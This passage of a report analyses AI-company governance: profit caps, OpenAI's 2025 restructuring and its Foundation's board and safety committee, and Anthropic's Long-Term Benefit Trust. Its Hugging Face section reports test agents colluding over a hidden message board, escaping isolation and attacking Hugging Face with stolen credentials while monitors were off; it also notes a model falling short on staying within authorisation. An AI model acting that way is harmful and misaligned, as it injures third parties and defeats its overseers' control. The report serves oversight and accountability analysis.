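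### Indifference is not caution

Investors who are sure of reaching their cap do seem fairly safe to put in charge. In the earlier example, a company can gain $20 billion by skipping six months of tests, at a 1 percent risk of an accident that bankrupts it. Suppose it would otherwise pay out $400 billion. Without a cap, its investors would expect to gain $15.8 billion from the early release. With a cap of $100 billion, they would receive none of the extra money and have a 1 percent chance of losing their $100 billion, so they would expect to lose $1 billion. The charity, if it cared only about its grant budget, would expect to gain $16.8 billion.

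The best argument for the swap is probably that the charity, unlike the investors, has a financial reason to hurry once the company is very successful.

But the investors' reason for caution is tiny compared with the $50 billion that everyone else can expect to lose. Waiting six months for their $100 billion would also cost them about $4.7 billion at an interest rate of 10 percent a year, so they would still prefer to release the model early. Even if they were indifferent, they would have no reason to study the safety tests, pay for better ones or replace a chief executive who ignored the results.

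A cap can also turn investors against safety measures that would be good for the company. Weiss imagines a startup worth $100 million with two equal shareholders, one of whom has a cap. The company could add a safety feature that might prevent lawsuits and has an even chance of raising the company's value to $120 million or lowering it to $90 million. The shareholder without a cap expects to gain $2.5 million. If the other shareholder's cap is $50 million, they would gain nothing from success and lose $5 million from failure, an expected loss of $2.5 million. If the cap is $5 million, their payout is the same either way, so a little goodwill is enough for them to support the feature. If the cap is $500 million, it makes no difference.

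So a low cap leaves room for good intentions, but investors are unlikely to put billions into a risky company for a small return.

Some investors would also care about things that a cap doesn't limit. According to Weiss, deals that included corporate investors supplied 89.7 percent of the money invested in generative AI startups in 2023 through mid-October. In a survey of 79 corporate venture funds, only 11 percent put financial goals ahead of strategic ones, such as early access to technology or new demand for their own products. A cloud company that has reached its cap may still want the next model quickly to sell to its customers.

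### Who should have control?

The charity's financial incentives are no better. It gets nothing from a moderate success and nearly everything from an enormous one, so its share resembles a call option and becomes more valuable as the possible outcomes become more extreme. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Chan Loui for 80,000 Hours, gave the example of a company with a 99 percent chance of making nothing and a 1 percent chance of making $100 trillion. The charity's claim would be worth about $1 trillion. If the company were certain to make $200 billion, the claim might be worth nothing. A charity that saw itself only as a grant-maker would therefore have reason to favour big gambles.

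The case for giving a charity control is that its directors can't keep the surplus and have a legal duty to consider what the money is for. Investors have no such duty, even if their profits are capped. A charity whose purpose is to make AI safe would fail at that purpose if it took a reckless risk to have more to give away.

Weiss reasonably objects that directors with no financial stake may have better motives but understand the technology less well than the founders, and may block a harmless product because they suspect the founders of greed. He thinks founders might make better decisions, despite wanting profits, where preventing harm depends mostly on technical skill. But his argument supports giving founders a seat on the board more than giving investors control, since investors also usually know less about the technology than the founders.

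### Collecting the surplus

After a swap, the investors would control how much the company reinvested, what it charged its partners and when it paid anyone.

Suppose the company in the first example sells its models to its largest investor for $50 billion less than they are worth. The company's payout falls from $400 billion to $350 billion. The investors still receive their $100 billion, so the charity bears the entire loss, and the largest investor also gains the $50 billion discount. Investors who have reached their cap therefore have a strong reason to take further profits in some other form.

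If the charity discovered a breach of contract, it could sue, and an attorney general might help, because a claim to the surplus is a charitable asset. But the charity would need its own accountants and lawyers and a right to inspect the company's books. A charitable laboratory would have more trouble suing, since its directors would owe their seats to the company.

### Influence without control

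During the turmoil over Altman's dismissal, the writer Ben Parr proposed a milder change in an opinion piece for The Information. He argued that a for-profit company and a nonprofit should have separate boards, and that the nonprofit should have "influence, but not control" over the company's fate. He wrote that he had helped carry out such a separation.

INSEAD's writers also favoured separate boards. Whether influence is enough depends on what rights come with it. A charity might elect a minority of the company's directors, receive its safety reports or have a veto over the release of dangerous models. A veto would give it a lot of power, but a right to be consulted could give it almost none. In either case, the charity's directors could no longer replace a chief executive who is failing the mission, which Karnofsky thinks is their most important power.

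Chan Loui made a related suggestion when OpenAI was planning to end the charity's control. She thought the charity might insist on some voting shares, so that it could at least take part in decisions and speak up for its original purpose.

### OpenAI's plan of December 2024

OpenAI came close to carrying out the swap. In December 2024, its board announced it was considering turning the business into a public benefit corporation, as Ghaffary (2024) reported in *OpenAI considers morphing into a for-profit business that risks triggering Elon Musk*. The nonprofit would hold shares in the new company, at a value set by independent financial advisers, and fund work in health care, education and science. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) describes this as the company buying its freedom from the nonprofit.

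Chan Loui wrote in ProMarket that the plan would turn OpenAI's structure "on its head" and make the nonprofit a typical corporate foundation under the company's control. This may be slightly overstated, because OpenAI said the nonprofit would hire its own leaders and staff, but the nonprofit would still have lost control of the AI work.

The plan reportedly removed the profit caps as well as making the swap. Suppose the charity in the earlier example traded its claim to the surplus for a quarter of the company's shares. It would get $20 billion instead of nothing if the company paid out $80 billion, but $100 billion instead of $300 billion if the company paid out $400 billion. The charity would do better with shares as long as the payout stayed below about $133 billion. The investors would bear three quarters of the cost of any delay, however successful the company became.

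OpenAI's main reason for the proposal was money. It said it needed more capital than it had expected, and that investors at this scale wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It told a court that its rivals could offer ordinary shares to employees as well as investors. It also complained that its structure didn't let the board directly consider the interests of the people who would finance the mission.

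Investors had set a deadline for these demands. Those in the last two funding rounds could reportedly reclaim $26.6 billion, plus interest, if OpenAI didn't change its structure in time, according to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*.

### The objections in Not for Private Gain

*Not for Private Gain* asked the attorneys general to stop the plan in April 2025. Hart and Zingales, who developed the theory of amoral drift, signed it.

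The signatories argued that even a fair price would not make up for the charity's loss of control. OpenAI's legal purpose is to make sure that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, and they said no grant budget would give the charity as much influence over that as control of a leading developer. They compared the plan to a charity for the safe use of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes.

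They listed what the public would lose. The people in charge of the technology would no longer owe the mission a duty that an attorney general could enforce. Artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI had reserved for the nonprofit to govern, would presumably belong to the company and its investors. Nobody knew whether the company would keep the promise to stop competing with a safer project that was close to success. In the letter, they also asked what had changed since May 2023, when Altman told Congress that OpenAI's structure kept it focused on its mission.

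The signatories also rejected the argument from competition. It depends on the idea that the world is better off if OpenAI wins the race, and they thought its record gave little support for that. They cited reports of hurried safety tests and a broken promise to give a fifth of its computing power to a safety team. In their view, the best reason to prefer OpenAI to its rivals was its duty to put humanity first, which the plan would remove. They added that if the aim was to beat China, OpenAI could help another American company instead.

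This part of the letter is only partly convincing. Control of a laboratory that can't pay for its research isn't worth much, and Chan Loui agreed that OpenAI would have become irrelevant if it had kept relying on donations. But she estimated in ProMarket that the company had attracted more than $20 billion under the capped-profit structure. The caps and the charity's control made it harder to raise money but didn't prevent it.

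The letter's argument was stronger when it separated the profit caps from control of the company. OpenAI objected to its capital structure largely because of the caps, and it had not explained why investors who wanted simpler shares also needed the charity to give up its power over the board.

The proposal also faced a legal obstacle. As Chan Loui explained in ProMarket, a charity generally needs a court's permission to change its purpose, and must show that the old one has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. OpenAI seemed to argue that it was changing only its activities, since a rich grant-maker would also benefit humanity. That argument might work for a charity with a general purpose, but Chan Loui thought it failed here because overseeing the development of the technology was this charity's main activity.

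### What control is worth to a charity

If the charity sold, someone would have to value what it gave up. In late 2024, when investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion, Chan Loui had heard estimates of the charity's interest ranging from $37 billion to about $80 billion, which is roughly half of the company's value. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* put the maximum at $78.5 billion, counting only the charity's share of the business, but suggested that the charity's biggest asset might be its control of the company.

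Buyers of ordinary companies commonly pay 20 to 40 percent extra for a controlling stake. On $37 billion, that would add $7 billion to $15 billion. Chan Loui understood that the nonprofit's lawyers agreed the nonprofit should receive such a premium. But the Not for Private Gain signatories complained that the plan, as OpenAI described it, put no value on control.

A control premium measures what control is worth to a buyer who wants to make money, but the charity wanted control for a different reason. Chan Loui said the charity stood to lose a rare position inside the company doing the work, which was "not a numerical amount". Wiblin suggested imagining an auction in which governments and technology companies could bid. This would probably produce a much higher price, but the highest bidder might be the sort of owner the charity was founded to guard against.

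Money is also a poor substitute because it is hard to spend well. Wiblin pointed out that foundations trying to influence AI have struggled to give away more than a few billion dollars, and that few outside projects affect what happens inside the leading companies. If the charity were paid in shares it couldn't sell for years, it might have little to spend anyway, and its wealth would depend on the profits of the company it was supposed to worry about.

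The strongest argument for selling is that the charity's control may not have been real. The board had already made one major decision that did not last. According to Chan Loui, the nonprofit had reported only about $19 million in assets for 2022, so it was negotiating against investors and employees with far more money. If the directors thought they could never use their power again, they might sensibly have traded it for cash and turned the charity into an independent watchdog. The risk was that the charity would be paid too little. Jill Horwitz, Chan Loui's colleague, has studied nonprofit health organisations that became for-profit, and concluded that some of the large foundations created by these conversions should have received much more.

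### What the swap would fix and what it would give up

A swap would make it easier to raise money and would give investors and founders a normal way to settle disputes with the board. Employees would be less likely to face directors whose aims they didn't share. If the company became enormously profitable, most of the money could still go to the public, provided the charity could enforce the cap.

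In return, the public would lose the only people with both a duty to put safety before profit and the power to dismiss the chief executive. That is a bad trade if the main worry is an accident, but more reasonable for someone who mainly fears that a few investors will become extremely rich, or who thinks governments should handle safety.

The structure OpenAI adopted is close to the opposite of this proposal. According to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, the attorneys general rejected the company's original plan, and after discussions with them OpenAI announced in May 2025 that its nonprofit would stay in control. Under the structure adopted that October, the charity kept the power to appoint the company's board, and investors received ordinary shares, apparently without a cap.

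## OpenAI since October 2025: a foundation that appoints the company's board

OpenAI negotiated its present structure with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Kathleen Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to become a for-profit company. She hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis, and worked with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes OpenAI's change of plan to their "engagement and prompting". OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the same period as nearly a year of constructive dialogue.

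### From the May 2025 plan to the October settlement

Under the plan that OpenAI announced on 5 May 2025, the nonprofit would stay in control, but the business would still become a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary, uncapped shares. OpenAI said that caps had made sense when one developer seemed likely to dominate, but not in "a world of many great AGI companies".

It did not explain what control would mean. In its letter to the attorneys general that month, Not For Private Gain (2025) doubted that even the power to dismiss the company's directors would be enough, because their replacements would have the same statutory duty to balance profit against the mission and might feel bound to make the same decision. The letter asked for a certificate of incorporation that put the mission first in everything, and for a way to enforce it.

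The attorneys general obtained part of this. Bonta's office and OpenAI signed a memorandum on 27 October 2025. The next day, Jennings announced that she would not object, and OpenAI completed the restructuring. The mission now comes first in decisions about safety and security, where a committee of the nonprofit has its own powers. In other decisions, the company's directors have the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation's board to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of others affected by the company's conduct, and its stated public benefit.

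| | 2019 to October 2025 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who directs the business? | The nonprofit, through a company it owned | OpenAI Group's own board, which the OpenAI Foundation appoints |
| Who can remove the people in charge? | The nonprofit's board | The Foundation's board and, within limits, other shareholders |
| When does the mission come first? | Always | In safety and security decisions |
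| What can investors earn? | A capped multiple of their investment | An unlimited return |
| What does the nonprofit own? | Reportedly about 2%, plus everything above the caps | 26% when the deal closed, plus a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold |
| Who has rights to artificial general intelligence? | The nonprofit; Microsoft's licences excluded it | The company; Microsoft's licences no longer exclude it |
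| What can the attorneys general enforce? | The nonprofit's duties, which covered the whole business | The nonprofit's duties, which cover less, plus the October agreements |

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the main source for this comparison, called the restructuring a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal but still contrary to its charitable mission. OpenAI kept its charter, including the promise to stop competing with a safer project that was close to success and help it instead. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the charter a key concession. However, the promise isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, so it probably isn't legally binding.

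### How the Foundation controls the company

When the deal closed, the Foundation held 26 percent of OpenAI Group, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. The Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, Class N, that only it holds, rather than from its 26 percent stake. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta in a similar way, though at OpenAI a charity holds the special shares.

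Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's board alone can appoint the company's directors for as long as the Foundation keeps its Class N shares. The board can also remove directors. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or its governance guidelines, sell itself or its main assets, issue more Class N shares, or create most other kinds of shares that give holders a vote for directors.

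Shareholders can also remove directors. Not For Private Gain found that the company's certificate of incorporation lets them do so by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. When the deal closed, a dismissal the Foundation opposed would have needed the support of about 90 percent of the other shares, assuming one vote per share, so it couldn't have passed without Microsoft. Investors can therefore threaten to remove a director they think too devoted to the mission, but the Foundation would choose the replacement.

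### The mission-only rule

When a decision concerns safety or security, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. In the earlier example, a company could gain $20 billion by skipping six months of tests. An ordinary PBC's directors could weigh that gain against the danger, but OpenAI Group's directors would have to ignore it.

This rule is much stricter than the PBC statute, but it still allows a director to be reckless in good faith. A director who sincerely believes that humanity will be better off if OpenAI builds artificial general intelligence first can vote for the early release without considering investors.

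The rule's scope is also unclear. The date of a model's release presumably counts as a safety decision. Not For Private Gain criticizes the apparent exclusion of lobbying, where the company's commercial interest may also conflict with its mission. A contract with the Pentagon might or might not count. OpenAI hasn't published its interpretation of "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell which decisions its directors make under the strict rule.

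In the *OpenAI Report Card*, published a year after the agreement, campaigners make a separate, less convincing complaint that OpenAI quietly removed safety from its mission. The memorandum leaves the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation unchanged, and Jennings's office describes that mission as including safe development. OpenAI may have changed how it describes itself, but that doesn't change the directors' legal duty.

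### The Safety and Security Committee and the attorneys general

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, not the company. It reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models and can require precautions, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The company and the Foundation also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

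Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs the committee. He can't be a director of the company, but he may attend all of its board and committee meetings. He receives everything the company's directors regularly receive and any extra material they get about safety and security. This access should reduce one weakness of the old board, whose members got most of their information from the chief executive. However, executives still write most of the papers Kolter reads.

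OpenAI must also give the Foundation any staff, technology and research it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. So the committee has a strong claim to its own analysts, and the Foundation's directors would share the blame if it didn't have them.

California's attorney general has several continuing rights under the memorandum:

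- Senior company managers must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year.
- The Foundation must give him 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a material reduction in its Class N rights. He can hire experts to examine the proposal at the Foundation's expense.
- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.
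- A San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

These are better terms than an attorney general usually has with a charity, because he will learn of trouble without having to look for it. But the 21 days' notice does not give him a veto, so he would have to persuade a court to stop a transaction he disliked.

The attorneys general can also enforce the Foundation directors' duties to its mission. Not For Private Gain argues that they could act if the committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons, or if the Foundation kept company directors who undermined the mission. A court would still have to decide whether the committee had been careless or disloyal rather than just wrong. The two sides might also argue over documents that the public has never seen, including the committee's contract with the company and a September 2024 board resolution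 that set out its powers.

### Nine directors on both boards

By November 2026, the Foundation had 11 directors. Nine of them also sat on the company's board:

- Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards
- Sam Altman, the company's chief executive
- Adam D'Angelo, the only director left from before November 2023
- Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation
- Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general
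- Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor
- Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive
- David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run banks

Only Kolter and Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI safety, served on the Foundation's board alone.

Vélez and Vince joined both boards in July 2026. Christiano's appointment followed on 9 September, about six weeks before OpenAI's deadline for having a second director who served only the Foundation. OpenAI had written that an existing director would "transition" to that role, but it appointed a newcomer. Jennings required only that two of the Foundation's directors stay off the company's board, and Christiano's appointment satisfies that condition. The Californian memorandum refers to a "current" director, so a strict reader might object, but even the *OpenAI Report Card*, produced by campaigners, accepts that he meets the requirement.

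OpenAI says the overlap between the two boards keeps the mission and commercial success moving together and avoids "fragmented governance". Fragmentation is a reasonable worry after 2023. A wholly separate board might understand the business poorly, learn of decisions late and end up in another public fight with the company's executives. Directors who also govern the business see its budgets and plans, so they can raise concerns early.

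Critics object that these directors supervise themselves. As Foundation directors, they owe their loyalty to a charity and the public, but as company directors they must also weigh shareholders' returns, except on safety and security matters. Not For Private Gain doubts that even conscientious people could consistently keep the two roles separate. It adds that if most of the directors are really loyal to the company, the Class N shares mainly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. There is some reason for this suspicion, since the Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a takeover bid from Elon Musk.

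The voting arithmetic also supports the critics' argument. With all 11 directors voting, the Foundation needs six votes to remove a member of the company's board. Kolter and Christiano would have to win over at least four directors who also sit on that board. In November 2023, by contrast, four of the six directors were enough to dismiss Altman, and three of those four did not work at OpenAI.

Kolter's position also weakens OpenAI's argument for the overlap. He can attend the company's meetings and read its papers without being one of its directors. If observers can be that well informed, OpenAI could give more Foundation directors the same access and remove them from the company's board. They could still object early but would have only one set of duties.

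The required remedy for divided loyalty is yearly training for the directors who serve on both boards. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give the training. It may help directors remember which duty applies in a particular meeting, but it doesn't give anyone else the power to correct them.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026) reconstructed the events from OpenAI's technical report, an independent investigation and press coverage.

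Agents that should have been working separately had been communicating through an improvised message board since 12 May. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents then joined a weekend attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on its servers, stole its credentials and copied private software. OpenAI's monitors, which read the models' written reasoning, weren't running on these tests. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to the police.

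Not For Private Gain concludes that OpenAI could have foreseen and avoided the incident. OpenAI's staff made the June and July decisions it describes. The public record doesn't show whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes, or whether the committee had approved the way OpenAI ran such tests. After the incident, OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation.

The incident exposes a possible gap in the committee's work. The committee is best known for its power to stop a release, but these agents did their damage before any release. Its authority also covers model development, so it could have asked how OpenAI confined unreleased models. It would need regular reports on failed safeguards to know that it should ask, because a director who reviews a finished model's test results may never hear about problems that occurred during testing.

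### Delays, pauses and a shelved release

The clearest evidence that the committee uses its powers comes from Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said that on two occasions "we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that on many others the committee's requests for more information had held up a release. He reported no resistance from the company. He was defending his own committee's work, but he was under oath, and a committee that existed only for show would not have made two formal requests. Not For Private Gain notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee made those requests. One or both may date from before October 2025, since the committee already had the power to require delays.

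OpenAI slowed its work several times later in 2026. In August it paused some training and testing as Astra, its next model, approached the level of hacking ability OpenAI calls critical. On 18 August it announced new safeguards and steps to slow training, and restarted its largest training run ten days later. In late September it temporarily halted training of some of its most advanced models, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

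OpenAI then decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an updated version of the model. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. Jain mentioned a trade-off with laziness, a model's tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult, on which GPT-6.1 Astra had done better than earlier models.

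| Decision | Who is on record as deciding? | What is known about the Foundation's part? |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal delays of models, dates unknown | The committee requested them | Kolter testified to them |
| Continuing hacking tests in June and resuming them in July 2026 | OpenAI's staff | Nothing |
| Investigating the Hugging Face incident | The company | OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation |
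| Slowing and restarting training in August 2026 | The company | Nothing |
| Halting some training in September 2026 | The company | Nothing |
| Not releasing GPT-6.1 Astra | The company, with its head of safety systems explaining why | Nothing |

The company's announcements don't show that either board or the committee ordered the pauses or stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. The committee may still have influenced these decisions without giving an order. Managers may have consulted it privately, or held back a model because they expected it to object. But they could also have made the same decisions without a committee, especially after weeks of bad publicity and with regulators asking questions.

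OpenAI's first annual report on its mission could settle much of this. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked for the report to cover the committee's interventions, what the committee heard before the attack on Hugging Face, and whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. OpenAI had not yet published the report, which was due about a month later.

The campaigners also found problems with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI had promised to review the policy every year but had not updated it since April 2025. The policy therefore omitted the committee's power to stop a release and the safeguards needed for a model with critical abilities. OpenAI nevertheless classed Astra as critical in cyber operations and improvised the safeguards. It had already announced that it would revise the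 policy.

### Does the committee have any staff?

Kolter and his colleagues are part-time directors supervising a company with thousands of employees. Not For Private Gain has argued since 2025 that the directors need full-time staff and consultants. Its September 2026 report found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company.

The Foundation has also been hiring people to run its grant-making. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) lists its appointments that March. Jacob Trefethen came from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving to run the Foundation's life sciences work. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, took charge of AI resilience, which includes model safety and preparation for biological threats. Anna Makanju, a former OpenAI vice president, became head of AI for civil society and philanthropy.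 The Foundation also appointed a finance chief and a director of operations and began looking for an executive director, but it still had no chief executive in September.

Taylor's testimony in the Musk trial suggests that he may not see the Foundation he chairs as an overseer. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he answered that the PBC "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The question was about research, so the campaigners may read too much into his answer. A foundation can supervise safety without running a laboratory, but it would need people to check the company's work, and Taylor didn't mention any.

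The committee may be borrowing staff from the company, as the memorandum allows. That would give it expertise quickly, but those employees would be examining their own managers' decisions and would presumably expect to return to their old jobs. Christiano's appointment adds a second Foundation-only director who can judge technical evidence for himself, though neither he nor Kolter can read everything a large laboratory produces.

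### Directors' outside interests and the Musk trial

The jury's verdict against Musk left the restructuring in place but didn't decide whether the Foundation is now doing its job. In the memorandum, California's attorney general reserved all his rights, and the *OpenAI Report Card* says his office is investigating the Hugging Face incident.

The lawsuit did reveal directors' outside investments. According to the campaigners, court filings showed that Altman, D'Angelo and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, held shares in the chip maker Cerebras. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. Altman also had a stake of roughly $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, a fusion company negotiating to sell power to OpenAI. In all, he held more than $2 billion of shares in about nine companies that did business with OpenAI. Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company that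 is one of OpenAI's "Frontier Partners".

The campaigners call this a pattern of self-dealing. The holdings alone don't prove that, because the deals may have been fair and OpenAI might have chosen the same suppliers anyway. But the holdings matter for the board's independence. A director whose other investments gain value as OpenAI grows may lose money if that growth slows, even if he owns no OpenAI shares.

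The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent. Employees and managers do not count as independent, and the company's own board decides whether any other relationship could compromise a director's judgement. Not For Private Gain accepts that OpenAI meets the requirement under a narrow definition, since Altman is the only manager on the board, but argues that most directors have business ties to OpenAI or interests in its industry. Vélez and Vince, for example, run companies that OpenAI features as customers on its website.

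The *OpenAI Report Card* adds that a House committee has opened an investigation, and that ten state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI goes public.

### The Foundation's $167 billion

In December 2026, the New York Times obtained a tax filing showing that the Foundation was the richest charity in the United States, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported. The Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) divides this into $140.2 billion of shares and $26.8 billion of rights to shares.

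Those rights are presumably the warrant that the Foundation received in the restructuring, which entitles it to more shares if OpenAI Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, or nearly 17 percent a year. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed when caution might serve the public better, and could influence the committee's decisions about releases. About a sixth of the Foundation's reported wealth depends on the warrant. The charity had a similar incentive under the old profit caps, though its shares now also let it gain from ordinary growth.

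The Foundation spends very little of this fortune. In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, up from $7.6 million in 2024, when it received $4,433 in contributions. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when OpenAI moved its work into the capped-profit company.

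In March 2026 the Foundation promised to give at least $1 billion within a year. It approved that much in eight months and had paid out several hundred million dollars by December. A private foundation with $167 billion in assets would have to spend about 5 percent of them a year, or more than $8 billion. Aprill, in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, explains why the Foundation still qualifies as a public charity, to which that minimum doesn't apply. The Foundation also has practical reasons to spend slowly, since nearly all of its money is in shares that don't yet trade on a stock exchange and a new grant-maker needs time to find good projects. But it has set no date for the $25 billion it has committed to health and AI resilience, and Altman told an interviewer in 2026 that he expected to have artificial general intelligence inside the company by the end of the year.

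Larger grants wouldn't make up for weak oversight. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that people tend to focus on whether the Foundation's wealth serves a charitable purpose. He thought it was just as important whether the product itself serves humanity, which a tax form can't show.

### What a share listing would change

According to Inside Philanthropy, OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026 but said it hadn't decided on the timing. It has strong reasons to go ahead. The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*, whose headline gives the sums in Singapore dollars, reports that OpenAI raised US$122 billion in March at a valuation of US$852 billion. Amazon promised $50 billion of that, but it will pay $35 billion of its share only if OpenAI goes public or achieves artificial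 general intelligence. Denar.mk's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари* reports that by December OpenAI was seeking another $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after earlier hoping for at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion. A listing would also benefit the Foundation, which could sell shares more easily to pay for its grants.

Issuing new shares also reduces the Foundation's percentage stake. If the $852 billion includes all of the new money, the March round alone would take that stake from 26 percent to about 22 percent. The Foundation would keep its Class N shares and still appoint every director. But other shareholders could then dismiss a director against its wishes with about 86 percent of their votes, instead of 90, and that threshold would fall further as OpenAI sold more shares. If OpenAI were listed, investors could also sue more easily over how directors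 balance profit and public benefit, since owning $2 million of a listed company's shares is enough.

Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers, including the committee's contract, will survive a stock market listing. The memorandum gives some protection, because the company can't weaken the Class N shares without the Foundation's approval. But the Foundation's board could choose to give them up, and nine of its 11 members also sit on the board of the company that would request the change. California's attorney general would then have 21 days to decide whether to go to court.

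## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

In September 2023, two months before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Anthropic described its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which gives outsiders less direct control over the company than OpenAI's board had over OpenAI. The trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic, elect part of its board, and the directors supervise the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei and his co-founders had left OpenAI in late 2020.

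Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said the founders wanted stability and didn't want their company to fall apart. She still thought Anthropic could have a crisis like OpenAI's, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, published about two weeks after Altman's dismissal.

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, sets out the present arrangement. A company files such a statement with the American securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. The first public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), appeared a week earlier and describes the governance in almost the same words. The amendment confirms that the trust elects a majority of the board. It also describes voting powers that Anthropic's founders didn't have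 before, which change how much control the trust's majority gives it.

### The trust's share

The trust owns one share of a special class, Class T, which earns nothing and has no vote on ordinary shareholder business. But the share lets the trust elect and remove the Class T directors, who hold most of the seats on the board. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* adds that the trustees vote the share as a unit and can't sell it.

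The trust acquired this majority in stages. In December 2023 it could elect one of five directors, and Anthropic expected that number to rise to three. The board has since grown to seven. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) used the company's certificate of incorporation to work out who had elected each director as of early October 2026. Common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The other four seats belonged to the trust, which had filled three of them with Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis.

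An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the trust could not dismiss the chief executive or any other employee, even after it had elected a majority of the board. That is accurate, but the trust can still bring about the chief executive's dismissal by electing directors who would vote for it and removing directors who refuse. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* also describes the trust's authority as a power over who sits on the board.

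### The trustees and their information

Anthropic intends the trust to have five trustees, with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Neil "Buddy" Shah, whose background is in global health, chairs it. Anthropic has appointed Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported another appointment on 21 October, five days before the company published its filing.

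In 2023 the trustees included Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes about AI, calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing. The backgrounds of Shah, Bernanke and Stubbs support him, since none of the three made his name studying how AI systems fail. Stubbs, an astrophysicist, can probably follow a statistical argument about test results better than most directors can. At OpenAI, by contrast, the two directors who serve only the Foundation are both AI specialists.

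Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, according to Anthropic's public description of the trust. The trust agreement, the contract that governs the trust, may contain other rules about selection, but Anthropic had not published it when loops wrote. The trust also doesn't have to make public filings of its own. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss edition of a Wall Street Journal report, calls the trust opaque.

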